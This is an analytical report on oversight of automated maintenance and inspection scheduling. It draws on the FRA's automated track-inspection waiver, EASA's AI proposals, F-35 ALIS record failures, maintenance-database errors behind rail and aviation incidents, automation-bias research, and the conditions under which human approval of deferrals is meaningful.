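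Both sides have a point. It would be unreasonable to require a sensor to catch nearly every defect if it replaces a single fallible check, and airlines that pooled their data could test such a sensor fairly quickly. But if sensors are to replace a whole series of checks on a critical part, clearer rules would establish what companies must prove, but companies would still have too few defects to test the sensors on. Introducing sensors gradually, while mechanics check the same parts, is slow but produces the evidence that both sides need.

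### European proposals on AI

Aviation regulators wrote most of these rules before airlines had software that learns from data. On November 10, 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering matters such as training data quality, the explanation of results and the role of people. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the agency would publish a second proposal in 2026 to build this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

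In a summary of its work for a September 2026 conference of regulators, EASA still described the 2025 document as a proposal and did not mention a second one. Its June 2026 guidance on reinforcement learning and advanced automation was also a draft, open for comment until August 12. Neither document was in force as of the September summary.

The proposals nevertheless indicate what a regulator might ask about a maintenance scheduler. EASA suggests asking which decisions a system may influence, what it should not be used for, and who remains responsible when automation is advanced. It also suggests asking how an operator would detect declining performance after the system enters service. For a program built to time optional work by cost, a good list of what it should not be used for would include mandatory checks.

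The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, probably does not regulate such a program directly. It affects aviation mainly through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law. When the EU writes aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account. EASA drafted its 2025 proposal in response to those requirements.

It is unclear whether maintenance software would count as a safety component. The case is stronger for a program that reads sensors on the aircraft and clears it to fly than for an office planning tool, although a wrong maintenance date from the planning tool could also lead to an accident. EASA may not need to settle this, because it intends to extend its framework later to areas of aviation that Article 108 does not name. European law already makes an aircraft's owner responsible for keeping it airworthy,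 and using software to plan the checks does not change that.

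## A field trial: fewer human track inspections under automated measurement in the United States

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail regulator, has let sensors replace some scheduled checks across a large part of the network, which aviation regulators have seldom done. Under a waiver granted on December 5, 2025, railroads may halve how often people inspect their main lines, as long as machines measure the track and two defect rates stay below fixed limits. Software does not choose the inspection dates, but the waiver has most of the parts of a safety envelope, and railroads must report the results every month.

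### What the machines measure and what people see

As a geometry car rolls over the track, it measures the gauge (the distance between the rails), the difference in height between the rails, and how far each rail strays from a smooth line. Newer systems ride unattended in ordinary trains. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's report to Congress, *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021), they measure gauge to within 0.04 inch. A walking inspector with good hand tools is more likely to be within an eighth of an inch, and on routine inspections, inspectors often just drive along the rails and look. The car also presses on the track as a train does, which McBeth (2021), writing for BNSF Railway, gave as one reason it is more accurate.

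Inspectors look for much more than the track's shape. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025), twelve senators who opposed the waiver counted 17 other kinds of safety problem, including broken ties, missing spikes and obstructions. The Association of American Railroads accepts in its *AAR ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) that people are best at checking vegetation, turnouts, and frogs, the castings where one rail crosses another.

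The two sides disagree about whether the other defects show up in the track geometry soon enough. Mike Rush, a senior vice president at the association, argued in The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* that if ties and ballast (the stone bed) fail, the track moves and the machine detects it. This argument is persuasive for slow decay across many ties, but much less so for a cracked joint or a fallen tree, which may not change the shape of the track before a train arrives.

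### From one test territory to a national waiver

Federal rules generally require two visual track inspections a week on busy or fast main lines. Railroads have always been free to add automated measurement, and needed permission only to reduce the visual inspections.

On September 26, 2018, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) let BNSF test replacing some visual inspections with automated measurement on 1,348 miles of track, mostly in rural Nebraska and Wyoming. In each phase of the test, BNSF used more automated measurement and fewer visual inspections, and it had to meet stricter safety benchmarks before moving to the next. Depending on the place and the class of track, visual inspections fell to between three a week and two a month. Five other large railroads later got similar programmes.

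The track inspectors' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), challenged BNSF's test in court. The FRA answered that nobody could test a reduced inspection schedule while railroads kept to the full one, and that the remaining visual inspections would catch defects the machines missed before those defects became dangerous. The D.C. Circuit found this reasoning adequate in *Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division/IBT v. Department of Transportation* (2019) and let the test continue.

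In January 2021 the FRA turned down BNSF's request to extend the scheme to its whole network, but granted a five-year waiver that added 4,635 miles between Chicago and Los Angeles. In 2022 it refused Norfolk Southern a similar waiver and refused BNSF a further expansion, telling BNSF that an advisory committee of railroads, unions and suppliers was still working on the question. Smith (2023), writing for a federal appeals court in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, said the agency had barely given a reason. In June 2023 the FRA refused again and gave a longer explanation.

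The committee's working group met 11 times without reaching agreement, and the FRA closed the task in March 2024. Three months later the court ordered the agency to expand BNSF's waiver. Smith (2024), in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, held that the FRA could not ignore the conditions for expansion it had set in 2021. Judge James Graves agreed that the refusal was unlawful but dissented from the order, arguing that meeting those conditions had never guaranteed expansion and that the court was overriding the agency's judgement on safety.

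The dissent points to a real problem in designing a safety envelope. A regulator that promises to loosen a limit once an operator meets certain targets may be bound by that promise, even if it later thinks of a better target.

On April 24, 2025, the Association of American Railroads asked for a waiver covering all its members. The FRA granted part of it in December.

### The terms of the waiver

The decision letter from the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) is stricter than the railroads' proposal on almost every point.

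| | Railroads' request | Waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections (normally two a week) | Two a month | One a week |
| Machine measurement | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Time to protect a severe geometry defect | 48 hours | None, once notified |
| Time to protect any other geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours from notification |
| Return to two visual inspections a week | After two months in a row over a limit | From the next inspection week |

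The FRA sorts track into classes by speed, with tighter tolerances for faster trains. A geometry defect is a measurement outside the tolerances for the track's current class. It counts as severe if the track would have to drop two or more classes, with slower trains, to comply. A railroad protects a defect by repairing it or taking another remedial step, such as slowing trains.

Railroads must keep machine-found defects at or below 2.0 per 100 miles tested, and severe ones at or below 0.1. They calculate both rates by the Saturday after each measurement run. If either rate exceeds its limit, two visual inspections a week resume that Sunday and continue until both rates are back within the limits. The FRA rejected the two-month grace period because it did not "adequately counter the derailment risk". It added that BNSF had met the 24-hour deadline without trouble and that nobody had justified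 a longer one.

These terms specify the action, deadline and default that were missing at Hatfield. The agency can also pause a railroad's waiver even if the railroad has met every condition, for example after derailments caused by bad track. Railroads must report every derailment on the covered lines within 24 hours, however small the damage.

### Weak points in the limits

The deadline for protecting a defect found by automated measurement starts when the railroad is notified, and the railroad counts as notified only once its own qualified employee has reviewed and validated the data. When an inspector finds a defect in person, the duty to act starts at once. If a car measures a severe defect at 8 p.m. on Friday and an analyst validates it at 8 a.m. on Monday, trains may have run over it at full speed for 60 hours without the railroad breaching the deadline. The FRA requires validation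 "promptly and without unreasonable delay" but sets no limit in hours, and the items it lists for the monthly report do not include the time of validation.

Another difficulty is that the limits apply to the average across a group of subdivisions, as railroads call their sections of line, and each railroad proposes its own groups. CSX put 40 subdivisions with about 4,516 miles of track into a single group, according to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026). Suppose CSX measures every mile once a month, and 39 subdivisions of average length each have one defect per 100 miles. The fortieth could have about 41 per 100 miles, roughly 20 times the limit of 2.0, before the group exceeded that limit.

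CSX would still have to protect each of those defects within 24 hours of validating it, but the average would hide the fact that one line was deteriorating and needed more human attention. Large groups do give a railroad a strong reason to fix its worst line, because it loses its relief on the whole group if it breaches a limit.

The rates also depend on how often a railroad measures. Once crews have repaired a defect, later runs do not find it, so extra runs add miles without adding many defects. In April 2026 CSX's machines found 60 geometry defects in 26,730 miles of testing, or 0.22 per 100 miles. If all that testing was on the waiver lines, the machines passed over each mile about six times. If they had passed over each mile once and found the same 60 defects, the rate would have been 1.3 per 100 miles.

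A railroad could lower its defect rate by measuring its good lines more often than its bad ones. For example, a group might have 100 miles of poor track that develops eight defects a month and 400 miles of good track that develops four. With one run over all the track, the rate is 12 defects per 500 miles measured, or 2.4 per 100 miles, which breaches the limit. A second run over only the good track lowers the rate to 12 per 900 miles, or 1.3 per 100 miles. Banning extra measurement would be foolish, because it is useful and the FRA wants more of it. A limit on defects per mile of track per month would remove the incentive.

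The most serious weakness is that both limits count only geometry defects found by machine, while the cancelled inspections would mostly have found other kinds of defects. If joint bars, the plates that connect rails, began cracking throughout a subdivision, neither rate would rise until the track geometry deteriorated. The FRA partly addressed this in BNSF's 2021 waiver, which included a measure of defects found by visual inspection. Under the 2025 waiver, railroads report these defects, but no limit applies to them.

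A defect that only people can see goes unnoticed for an average of 3.5 days with one inspection a week, compared with about 1.8 days with two, even if inspectors never overlook it. If the defect takes five days to become dangerous, inspections three and four days apart will always catch it in time, while weekly inspections will be too late in two cases out of seven. Under the railroads' original request, inspections would have been too late in about two cases out of three.

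Reversion is an odd remedy for a bad geometry score, since visual inspection finds few geometry defects. It works mainly as a penalty, because the railroad loses its saving until it improves the track. The conditions also do not require automatic reversion when data are missing. A railroad that misses a measurement run has to list the gap in its monthly report and describe anything it did to reduce the risk.

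### Flattering the figures

Whether track counts as defective depends on train speed, so a railroad can eliminate defects by slowing its trains. Track too rough for 60 mph may be legal at 40. A railroad could impose a temporary speed limit, known as a slow order, on a whole line the day before the geometry car arrives, record a low defect rate, and lift the limit the day after.

The FRA anticipated this. It encourages railroads to slow trains over track they already know to be poor, but requires them to repair the track before lifting the restriction. The decision letter cites a blanket slow order that is lifted after the run, with no maintenance done, as an example of data manipulation.

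This will be hard to enforce. Railroads do not have to include their repair records in the monthly reports, but they must produce them if the FRA asks. The reports list any earlier slow order at the site of each defect, but they would omit a slow order that kept a measurement from counting as a defect. The FRA can send its own geometry cars over the same lines and compare results. It could also look for speed restrictions that begin shortly before measurement runs and end shortly after them.

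The railroad could also understate defects during validation. Every reading beyond tolerance counts as a defect unless the railroad's reviewer judges it erroneous. Some readings are errors, such as a false spike in gauge where the car crosses a frog. But each rejected reading also lowers the defect rate and removes the duty to protect the track, and the reviewer works for the company that benefits. If somebody else checked a sample of rejected readings on the ground, the results would show whether reviewers are rejecting real defects.

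### Where "4.54 against 0.01" comes from

Supporters of automation most often quote the statistic that visual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles while automated inspection found 4.54. The Hill repeated it in December 2025. Smith's 2023 opinion attributes it to "observation by BNSF", so it is the company's own figure, not a finding by the court or the FRA.

*Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* (Stephens, 2024) quotes a BNSF filing that gives the counts behind the smaller number. BNSF's inspectors found 4,796 geometry defects in 39.2 million miles of inspection, or 0.012 per 100 miles. Its geometry cars found 64,657 while covering 97% fewer miles, or about 5.5 per 100 miles. The 4.54 figure apparently comes from the test territory alone, where BNSF combined machines with fewer visual inspections, so the two quoted numbers would describe different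 track.

The figures also cover only geometry defects, which are what the machines are designed to find. A broken tie that an inspector reported would not count. Dividing by miles also makes the inspectors look less productive, because they went over the same track repeatedly but could find each defect only once. They covered about 33 times as many miles as the machines. The machines found about 450 times as many defects per mile, but 13 times as many in total.

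Thirteen times is still a large advantage, and the union does not dispute that machines are better at finding geometry defects. The association's fact sheet gives another figure, from a test in which machines found 200 times as many defects. BNSF told the FRA that automated systems identified 99.5% of its geometry defects in 2019, a ratio of 199 to one, so the two claims may have the same origin.

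### Why fewer geometry defects do not settle the matter

Defect rates did fall during the tests. BNSF reported a 63% drop on its Chicago–Los Angeles route in three months of 2021 compared with 2020. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* reports a nearly fivefold reduction during Norfolk Southern's test between Norfolk, Virginia, and Portsmouth, Ohio.

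Extra testing can account for part of any such fall in the defect rate. In McBeth's figures for North Dakota, BNSF's rate dropped from 12.33 to 2.32 defects per 100 miles while the miles tested rose from 9,380 to 23,212. The rate fell by 81%, but the number of defects found fell by only 53%, from about 1,157 to 539, which is still a real improvement.

A bigger problem is that the railroads increased automated measurement and reduced visual inspection at the same time, and the extra measurement would have reduced geometry defects anyway. In its 2023 refusal, the FRA said that the relevant comparison is between automated measurement with full visual inspection and automated measurement with reduced visual inspection, and Smith accepted this in a 2024 opinion. Few of the tests allowed that comparison. The FRA says that several railroads never went below the normal number of visual inspections,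 and it concluded only that the programmes had shown "potential safety benefits" from automated measurement.

Derailments are the most important outcome, and in November 2021 the FRA told Congress that none related to track geometry had occurred on any test territory. BNSF's test lasted a little over two years. By the rule of three, seeing no such derailments in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3 a year on its territory. The record also covers only derailments that more measurement should prevent, not those that begin with a defect only a person would have seen.

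The national waiver covers far more track, but its five years may still be too short to show whether fewer inspections lead to more derailments. Suppose the covered lines would normally have 100 derailments a year caused by bad track. Fewer inspections might raise that to 110, but chance alone moves such a count by about ten from one year to the next. Detecting the increase would take roughly eight years of data before the change and eight after it. Severe derailments are rarer, so an increase in those would take even longer to detect.

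### The dispute between railroads and unions

The railroads' best argument is that inspectors who no longer have to drive every mile twice a week can spend longer on switches and other places that machines inspect poorly. Norfolk Southern said that in its 18-month test this led to improvements in areas that the automated system cannot check. If that is right, the remaining inspections could be better, and the waiting-time calculation would overstate the loss. This is the most relevant evidence any railroad has offered, but it is the company's own account, and The Hill's report gives no figures.

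The association had claimed that the waiver would lead to earlier detection of defects, fewer injuries to inspectors and greater efficiency. In response, the FRA invited each railroad to propose a way of measuring any of these benefits and to report the results monthly. A fall in train crew injuries, for instance, would not count, because it is unrelated to reducing inspections. CSX declined to take part.

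The unions' strongest point is that railroads could have used the machines without the waiver. Jared Cassity of SMART-TD, a union of train crews, told Lassen (2025), in *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*, that the real aim was to cut labour and please shareholders. The waiver changes only the legal requirement for human inspections, so the safety case depends on the effect of removing them. The FRA still answers, as it did in 2019, that it cannot learn the effect of fewer inspections without allowing fewer. That is a fair defence of an experiment, but a weaker one for an experiment on this scale, because comparing matched lines, some with full visual inspection and some without, might have produced a clearer answer at less risk.

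BMWED also argues that the machines cannot detect 74% of track defects. It describes this figure inconsistently, once as a share of all track defects and once as a share of those that inspectors find. Neither version accounts for how dangerous the defects are. The FRA did not adopt a percentage, but it permitted a smaller reduction in inspections than requested, citing public concern about visual inspections as one reason.

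Roy Morrison, the union's safety director, said that an inspector who sees the same track twice a week will often sense that something is wrong before knowing what it is. Inspectors may also notice several small faults that could together derail a train, even if none would register alone. After an Amtrak train derailed at Joplin, Montana, in 2021, the NTSB similarly wrote that automated inspection should not replace a person physically examining the track. In its decision letter, the FRA acknowledges the value that commenters placed on experience but does not try to measure what inspectors lose by seeing the track once a week instead of twice.

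### The first months

Four large railroads began operating under the waiver in 2026. Union Pacific started on March 29 with 2,198 miles of track in ten groups. BNSF, with nearly 24,000 miles in two territories, started in the south on April 5 and planned to add the north on July 5. CSX planned to start on July 1, and the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours the technology, confirms that CSX began that month. Norfolk Southern followed on August 2.

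The FRA committed to publishing the monthly reports with its own analysis. The table below gives BMWED's totals from the railroads' early submissions. The first three rows show data from before each railroad's start date.

| Submission | Defects of all kinds found by people | Geometry defects found by people | Defects found by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF, baseline | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific, baseline | 645 | 16 | 35 |
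| CSX, April baseline | 252 | 0 | 60 |
| BNSF South, first month | 2,560 | Not given | 157 |
| Union Pacific, first month | About 610 | Not given | 90 |

The union emphasises that people found many times more defects than machines, the reverse of the comparison the railroads prefer. Its comparison counts every kind of defect found by people but only geometry defects found by machines. Among geometry defects, machines found 82% of BNSF's baseline total and 69% of Union Pacific's. Both shares are well below the 99.5% that BNSF reported for 2019.

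In BNSF's baseline, inspectors found at least 42 severe geometry defects and the machines found ten. The severe-defect limit of 0.1 per 100 miles counts only the ten found by machine. The union's summary does not explain the difference. Inspectors may have reached their defects before the machines did, but if the machines had already passed over them, the limit is missing many of the severe defects it was meant to catch.

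At CSX, inspectors sent to verify defects flagged by the automated system could not confirm a third of them. Some were probably false alarms, but others may have been real defects that appear only under the weight of a train, so an inspector with a hand gauge on empty track would not see them.

BMWED says that both Union Pacific and BNSF had gaps in machine coverage in the early months, and that the FRA had to monitor them to make sure they did not cut visual inspections where measurement had lapsed. The union does not mention any railroad exceeding a limit and reverting. CSX's baseline rate of machine-found defects was about a ninth of the limit, so it could rise about ninefold without exceeding the limit. The union also complains that the railroads submitted summaries instead of the full measurements, which leaves outsiders unable to check the rates. The FRA's condition requires "all TGMS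 inspection records" (TGMS is the track geometry measurement system), and the two sides may read that differently.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged the 2025 waiver in court. The union has gone to Congress instead. Roll Call reported that a House committee voted 35–31 on May 21 to add an amendment by Representative Dina Titus to a transport bill. The amendment would require two visual inspections a week by law and, according to BMWED (2026), machine measurement as well. The full House and the Senate have not yet voted on it.

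Norfolk Southern trains derailed four times near Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, twice after the waiver took effect there. Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that the company had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the machines only as a supplement, so neither the derailments nor a good record on those lines would show whether fewer inspections are safe. The FRA has told railroads that it will not accept data from lines with full visual inspection as evidence that fewer inspections are safe. After the first year, it will decide whether to let them cut inspections further.

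## Audits and experiments: errors in maintenance software and how people respond to them

Maintenance software works from a database of parts, dates and intervals. If an entry is wrong, the software can keep within every limit and still clear an aircraft to fly with an overdue part. People are much more likely to notice an error that grounds a healthy aircraft, which brings complaints the same day, than one that hides a due inspection, which may cause no trouble for years.

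### False alarms on the F-35

The F-35 fighter's Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) is a well-documented case of software grounding healthy aircraft. It manages maintenance, spare parts and mission planning. Certain parts have an electronic record of their history and remaining life, and under F-35 policy an aircraft may fly only when ALIS holds the records of all such parts installed on it. An aircraft with missing records therefore stays on the ground, which is the strict default that a safety envelope needs.

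The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, visited five of the ten American F-35 sites for its report *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020). Users at all five said that records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing, so ALIS signalled that aircraft should stay on the ground even though mechanics often knew the parts were safe. One site had between 0 and 400 such problems a week during six months of 2019. The Defense Department's inspector general found that 213 of the 263 spare parts delivered to one site in June 2018 came without records.

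Squadron leaders could overrule the system and often did. Users at the site with up to 400 problems a week said leaders commonly let an aircraft fly with more than 20 bad records that ALIS had flagged. GAO found that the practice varied by site and type of part. One commander generally wanted the data fixed before a flight, but said the squadron would fly without the fix in wartime.

To correct a record, a squadron following the system had to send a request to the contractor, and an answer could take months. At one site, unresolved requests, mostly about part records, grounded aircraft for 9,262 hours in a year, or 9% of possible flight hours.

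Staff also stopped trusting ALIS and kept their own records. One site estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, roughly the work of three to five people. Some of those records were of inspection deadlines, kept in files that had no default to replace ALIS's very strict one. Users at one site warned that somebody could overlook a critical item in a spreadsheet.

Users also feared that squadrons used to dismissing false alerts would dismiss a real one. Suppose a squadron gets 200 alerts a week and one in 2,000 concerns a part that has actually expired. A real alert then arrives about every ten weeks. Checking each alert for 15 minutes would take 50 hours a week, which few squadrons would keep up for long. The audit's figures are mostly users' estimates from single sites, and they do not show how many of the dismissed alerts were real.

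The Defense Department began upgrading ALIS in January 2020 and chose a new name for the upgraded system, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). In notes on its recommendations, GAO describes the renaming as complete in one place and as still to come in another, so it is unclear how far the change has gone. GAO had been asking since 2014 for a way to measure the system's performance. In April 2026 the department documented one, with targets such as how quickly users can complete certain maintenance tasks, and GAO closed its recommendations. The department now measures the system's performance, but that does not show that the part records have improved.

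GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% to 44% between fiscal years 2021 and 2025. Too many other things affect that figure to judge ODIN by it.

### A late engine modification at Air India Express

In 2023 EASA issued an airworthiness directive on LEAP-1A engines, which power some Airbus A320s. Some seals and rotating parts had manufacturing faults, and if one failed, the engine could throw out debris with enough energy to damage the aircraft. Air India Express, Air India's budget subsidiary, missed the directive's fixed deadline on one engine.

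Arab News' *Regulators warned Air India Express about delay on Airbus engine fix* (2025), a Reuters article, reports that an audit by India's aviation regulator flagged the lapse in October 2024 and that a confidential memo to the airline followed in March 2025. The airline told Reuters that its technical team had missed the date because of a records migration on its monitoring software, and that it fixed the problem soon after finding it.

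More seriously, the memo said that somebody had "apparently" altered or forged entries in AMOS, the airline's maintenance software, to make it look as if the work had been done on time. The airline did not address this directly when Reuters asked, but said it had removed its quality manager from the post and suspended its deputy continuing airworthiness manager. The migration, which could explain why the work was late, would not explain altered or forged entries.

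A source told Reuters that the aircraft made only a few trips after the deadline, so the added danger was probably small. But a false entry defeats even a hard constraint, because the scheduler will not book a job that the database lists as finished. An airline can guard against false entries by logging every change in a record that users cannot edit, and by checking completed jobs against other evidence. For example, if mechanics replaced engine parts in May, the stores should have issued those parts by then. Before switching to a new system, the airline can compare every open deadline in the old and new systems and investigate any differences.

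### Inspections that the software never scheduled

On August 12, 2020, a passenger train travelling at 73 mph near Carmont in Scotland hit debris that rain had washed out of a drainage trench. The driver, the conductor and a passenger died, according to RAIB (2022), the final report of Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch.

A contractor had finished the drain in 2012 for Network Rail, which owns the track and plans inspections with a system called Ellipse. RailStaff reports that nobody made an entry in Ellipse when the work ended, so Network Rail never set up an inspection regime. The Press and Journal quotes the investigators as saying that the maintenance database listed only the section of the drain closest to the track. They found no evidence that anyone had inspected the steep part above it in almost eight years. Staff carried out an inspection in May 2020 with a hand-held computer,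 but if the computer took its tasks from the database, the steep part would not have been among them.

The software worked as designed. The failure came when the builder should have handed the drain over to its maintainers. Network Rail's procedures called for a series of forms, including a schedule of the details needed to maintain the new drain. RAIB reports that Network Rail could find only one, a survey from before the work began. The builder had also departed from the design, and investigators found no drawings of the drain as built. Like the Carmont drain, five of the 11 drainage projects that investigators sampled had never been entered in the asset management system.

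An inspection might not have prevented the accident. The landowner photographed slight erosion on the drain's surface in December 2012. RAIB thought it very unlikely that anyone would have immediately recognised this as the start of a sudden washout, but said the erosion was clear evidence of a problem that needed action. Regular inspections would at least have given inspectors repeated chances to ask where the water was coming from.

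The investigators recommended that Network Rail find everything built in Scotland since 2012 that needs routine inspection, make sure its systems list all of it, and audit the database for errors. The rail regulator, ORR (2025), was still following up on that recommendation in May 2025.

Southwest Airlines made a similar mistake. It left a required inspection interval out of its tracking system and missed the deadlines for checking backup hydraulic systems on 128 Boeing 737s, according to Aviation Week's *Southwest Probing Maintenance-Tracking Issue Behind Missed Inspections*. A mechanic who forgot an inspection would usually have missed it on only one aircraft, but this omission affected all 128.

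A wrong date can have the same effect as a missing one. Aerossurance's *Technical Records* describes a jack that retracts an aircraft's nose wheel and needs an overhaul every six years or 12,000 cycles. The last overhaul was in September 2008, but the database counted the six years from April 1, 2009, when mechanics first fitted the jack. Planners therefore thought they had until the end of March 2015. When mechanics removed the jack that February, it was about five months overdue.

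In an account published by the New Zealand Civil Aviation Authority, a maintenance controller admits leaving a hydraulic pump out of a tracking spreadsheet, even though the aircraft's logbooks plainly listed it. The controller then checked the spreadsheet against the logbooks and the maintenance manual, and soon found more errors. One expired component had limits in both calendar time and flight hours, but the spreadsheet tracked only calendar time.

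| Error | Effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| F-35 part records missing or corrupt | Healthy aircraft grounded | Mechanics noticed immediately |
| Air India Express deadline lost in a migration, by the airline's account | Engine work late | Regulator's audit |
| Most of the Carmont drain missing from the database | No known inspection in almost eight years | Fatal accident |
| Southwest interval missing from the tracking system | Checks missed on 128 aircraft | The airline discovered it |
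| Jack's overhaul life counted from the wrong date | Overhaul five months late | An engineer read the part's own log card after its removal |

People caught the hidden errors when they looked at something other than the schedule, such as a log card, a logbook or a manual. Checking only that every listed job is on time will not reveal that a job is missing from the list. Because these errors were all found, the cases cannot show how many similar ones remain in databases.

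### Why advice to defer is harder to check

When software recommends an early inspection, the airline learns something about the advice within days, because a mechanic opens the panel and checks for a defect. If it recommends a deferral, nobody opens the panel, and the next few weeks look the same whether the advice was good or bad.

Even the later inspection does not clearly show whether deferring the check was safe. If a mechanic finds a crack in September on a part due for a check in March, the crack may have been there in March or started in July. When defects are rare, finding the part sound also proves little.

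An operator can get better evidence by doing a random sample of the checks proposed for deferral on their original dates. This works well for wear that mechanics can measure, because every sampled check gives a measurement to compare with the software's estimate, but it works badly for rare defects. An airline that has 2,000 checks a year proposed for deferral and does 5% of them on time would need 30 years of clean results to show that fewer than one in 1,000 of these checks would find a defect.

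Planners also have an incentive to accept deferrals. If they insist on an inspection that finds nothing, colleagues can see that it used up hangar time. A bad deferral probably saves money at first, and the planner who accepted it may have changed jobs before the part fails.

### Experiments on following automated advice

Audits show that people overrule software that often gives false alarms. Psychologists have studied the opposite problem, in which people put too much trust in a computer that is usually right. The best-known experiments involved simulated flying rather than maintenance.

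In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had volunteers watch gauges during a simulated flight. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions. People using the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, while people without an aid missed only 3%. Participants also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted the gauges, which were always correct.

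In a follow-up published in 2000, *Accountability and automation bias*, the same researchers told some participants that they would be held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants made fewer errors of both types. Accountability for other things, such as speed, would not necessarily have the same effect, and a maintenance planner may be accountable mainly for on-time departures.

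The percentages do not carry over to a maintenance office. Planners have far more training than the volunteers had, and usually more time. But the volunteers could read the right answer on a gauge in front of them, while a planner reviewing a deferral may have only the database that the software used. If any of the experimental findings apply to maintenance, the one about missed events probably does, because an inspection missing from the schedule is an event that the computer did not flag.

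### Four signatures at Audenshaw

In September 2024 a freight train derailed on a bridge at Audenshaw, near Manchester, when the rails spread apart under it. The screws that held the rails to the long timbers beneath them had broken from metal fatigue. RAIB's *Report 10/2025* (2025) shows that a manager's approval can achieve little. The track section's managers and supervisors wrote inspection reports, and a track maintenance engineer signed them.

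| Inspection | What the report recorded | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Screws had been shearing off, and staff would keep monitoring | Engineer signed in September; no evidence of further investigation |
| August 2023 | Screws had sheared again; staff replaced them and fitted temporary tie bars | Engineer signed in September; no record of planned follow-up inspections |
| February 2024 | Width and alignment of the track needed correcting within six months | Engineer signed, and staff created work orders |
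| June 2024 | The same correction was still needed | Engineer signed in July; the old work order had been replaced by a new one |

There is no evidence that anyone had finished the correction when the train derailed. Replacing a work order also makes a delay harder to see, because an old job can reappear on the list as a new one. Scheduling software could prevent this by keeping the original due date on every replacement order and counting how many times the job has been rescheduled.

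The people signing lacked much of the information they needed. Investigators could not get most records from before mid-2022, and a new engineer took over the post in 2023 with a limited handover. The section manager who inspected the bridge in 2024 told RAIB that they did not know about the repeated screw failures. The records in Ellipse also did not match the depot's separate register of tie bars. Tie bars on this type of track require a special inspection every seven days, so a missing entry could remove a whole series of inspections.

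Trains with cameras had replaced the basic visual inspections that patrollers used to make on foot. Pictures taken nine days before the derailment showed missing and raised screws, but the software was set up to detect faulty rail clips, not to recognise screws. It reported faulty clips at the same end of the bridge month after month. Over the years, staff had responded to the loose clips by fitting twice as many. RAIB calculated that this put more load on the screws and made them more likely to break.

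The engineer who took over in May 2023 did catch one error. Supervisors were inspecting the timbers every 24 weeks instead of every 16, because nobody had adjusted the inspections after freight traffic grew more than tenfold in 2015. Investigators attributed this to staff competence, not to a software fault. They estimated that a screw would last 20 to 40 years with one train a day but only two to four years with ten, so the increase in traffic greatly shortened the warning period.

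Network Rail has since changed how it records inspection and maintenance work, according to RSSB's *Freight derailment at Audenshaw*.

### What human approval needs

Requiring a person to approve each deferral is a safeguard whose value depends on what that person can do in practice. Regulators already rely on qualified people to judge some monitoring data and validate track measurements.

Time is the easiest requirement to calculate. Suppose software proposes 200 deferrals a day and a planner has two hours to review them. That leaves 36 seconds for each, enough to read only the part's name and the new date. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the full list would take about 33 hours. The operator can let the software reschedule work on cabin lights and coffee makers within their limits without review, and send the planner only the proposals that affect safety. Twelve of those would fit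 into the two hours.

The reviewer also needs information that the software did not supply. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe and a planner with independent evidence catches 80% of those, so that only one proposal in 5,000 is both unsafe and approved. If the unsafe proposals result from wrong overhaul dates in the database, a planner who checks them against the same database will catch almost none. For a safety-critical part, the approval screen should therefore show the last actual measurement, the original due date, earlier deferrals and any repeated defects, with a link to the source document.

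Giving planners enough authority is harder. Refusing a deferral may ground an aircraft or cancel a train, and a planner has to be able to refuse without first persuading the person whose budget suffers. F-35 commanders had plenty of authority, but they used it to overrule the cautious answer. It would be safer to let one qualified person refuse a deferral alone, but require approval from a second person, outside the operation, before anyone overrides a limit. A deferral request that gets no response should count as refused, so that an overloaded planner causes delays that people will notice rather than unsafe deferrals they would miss.

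Under this arrangement, planners will refuse some harmless deferrals because refusing is safer for them personally, and the extra work will take hangar space and staff from other aircraft. An operator that sees this should improve the evidence planners see on screen before it weakens their right to refuse.

Approval has probably become a formality when planners accept nearly everything within seconds, or when the same job comes back repeatedly with a new date. A low refusal rate alone is weak evidence, because planners would also refuse few proposals from good software. A more direct test is to plant some unsafe proposals among the real ones, with a block that stops them from taking effect, and count how many the planner catches. If the planner catches all of 20 planted proposals, we can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about one in seven. This is a useful check on attention, but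 the result is far too weak to justify making human approval the only barrier against a fatal failure.

Requiring a planner to approve deferrals cannot catch an inspection that is missing from the system. At Carmont and Southwest, the software never proposed a deferral, so a planner would have had nothing to refuse. Finding those errors requires separately and regularly checking the schedule against the manufacturer's manual, the regulator's directives and the equipment itself, preferably by somebody who did not build the schedule.
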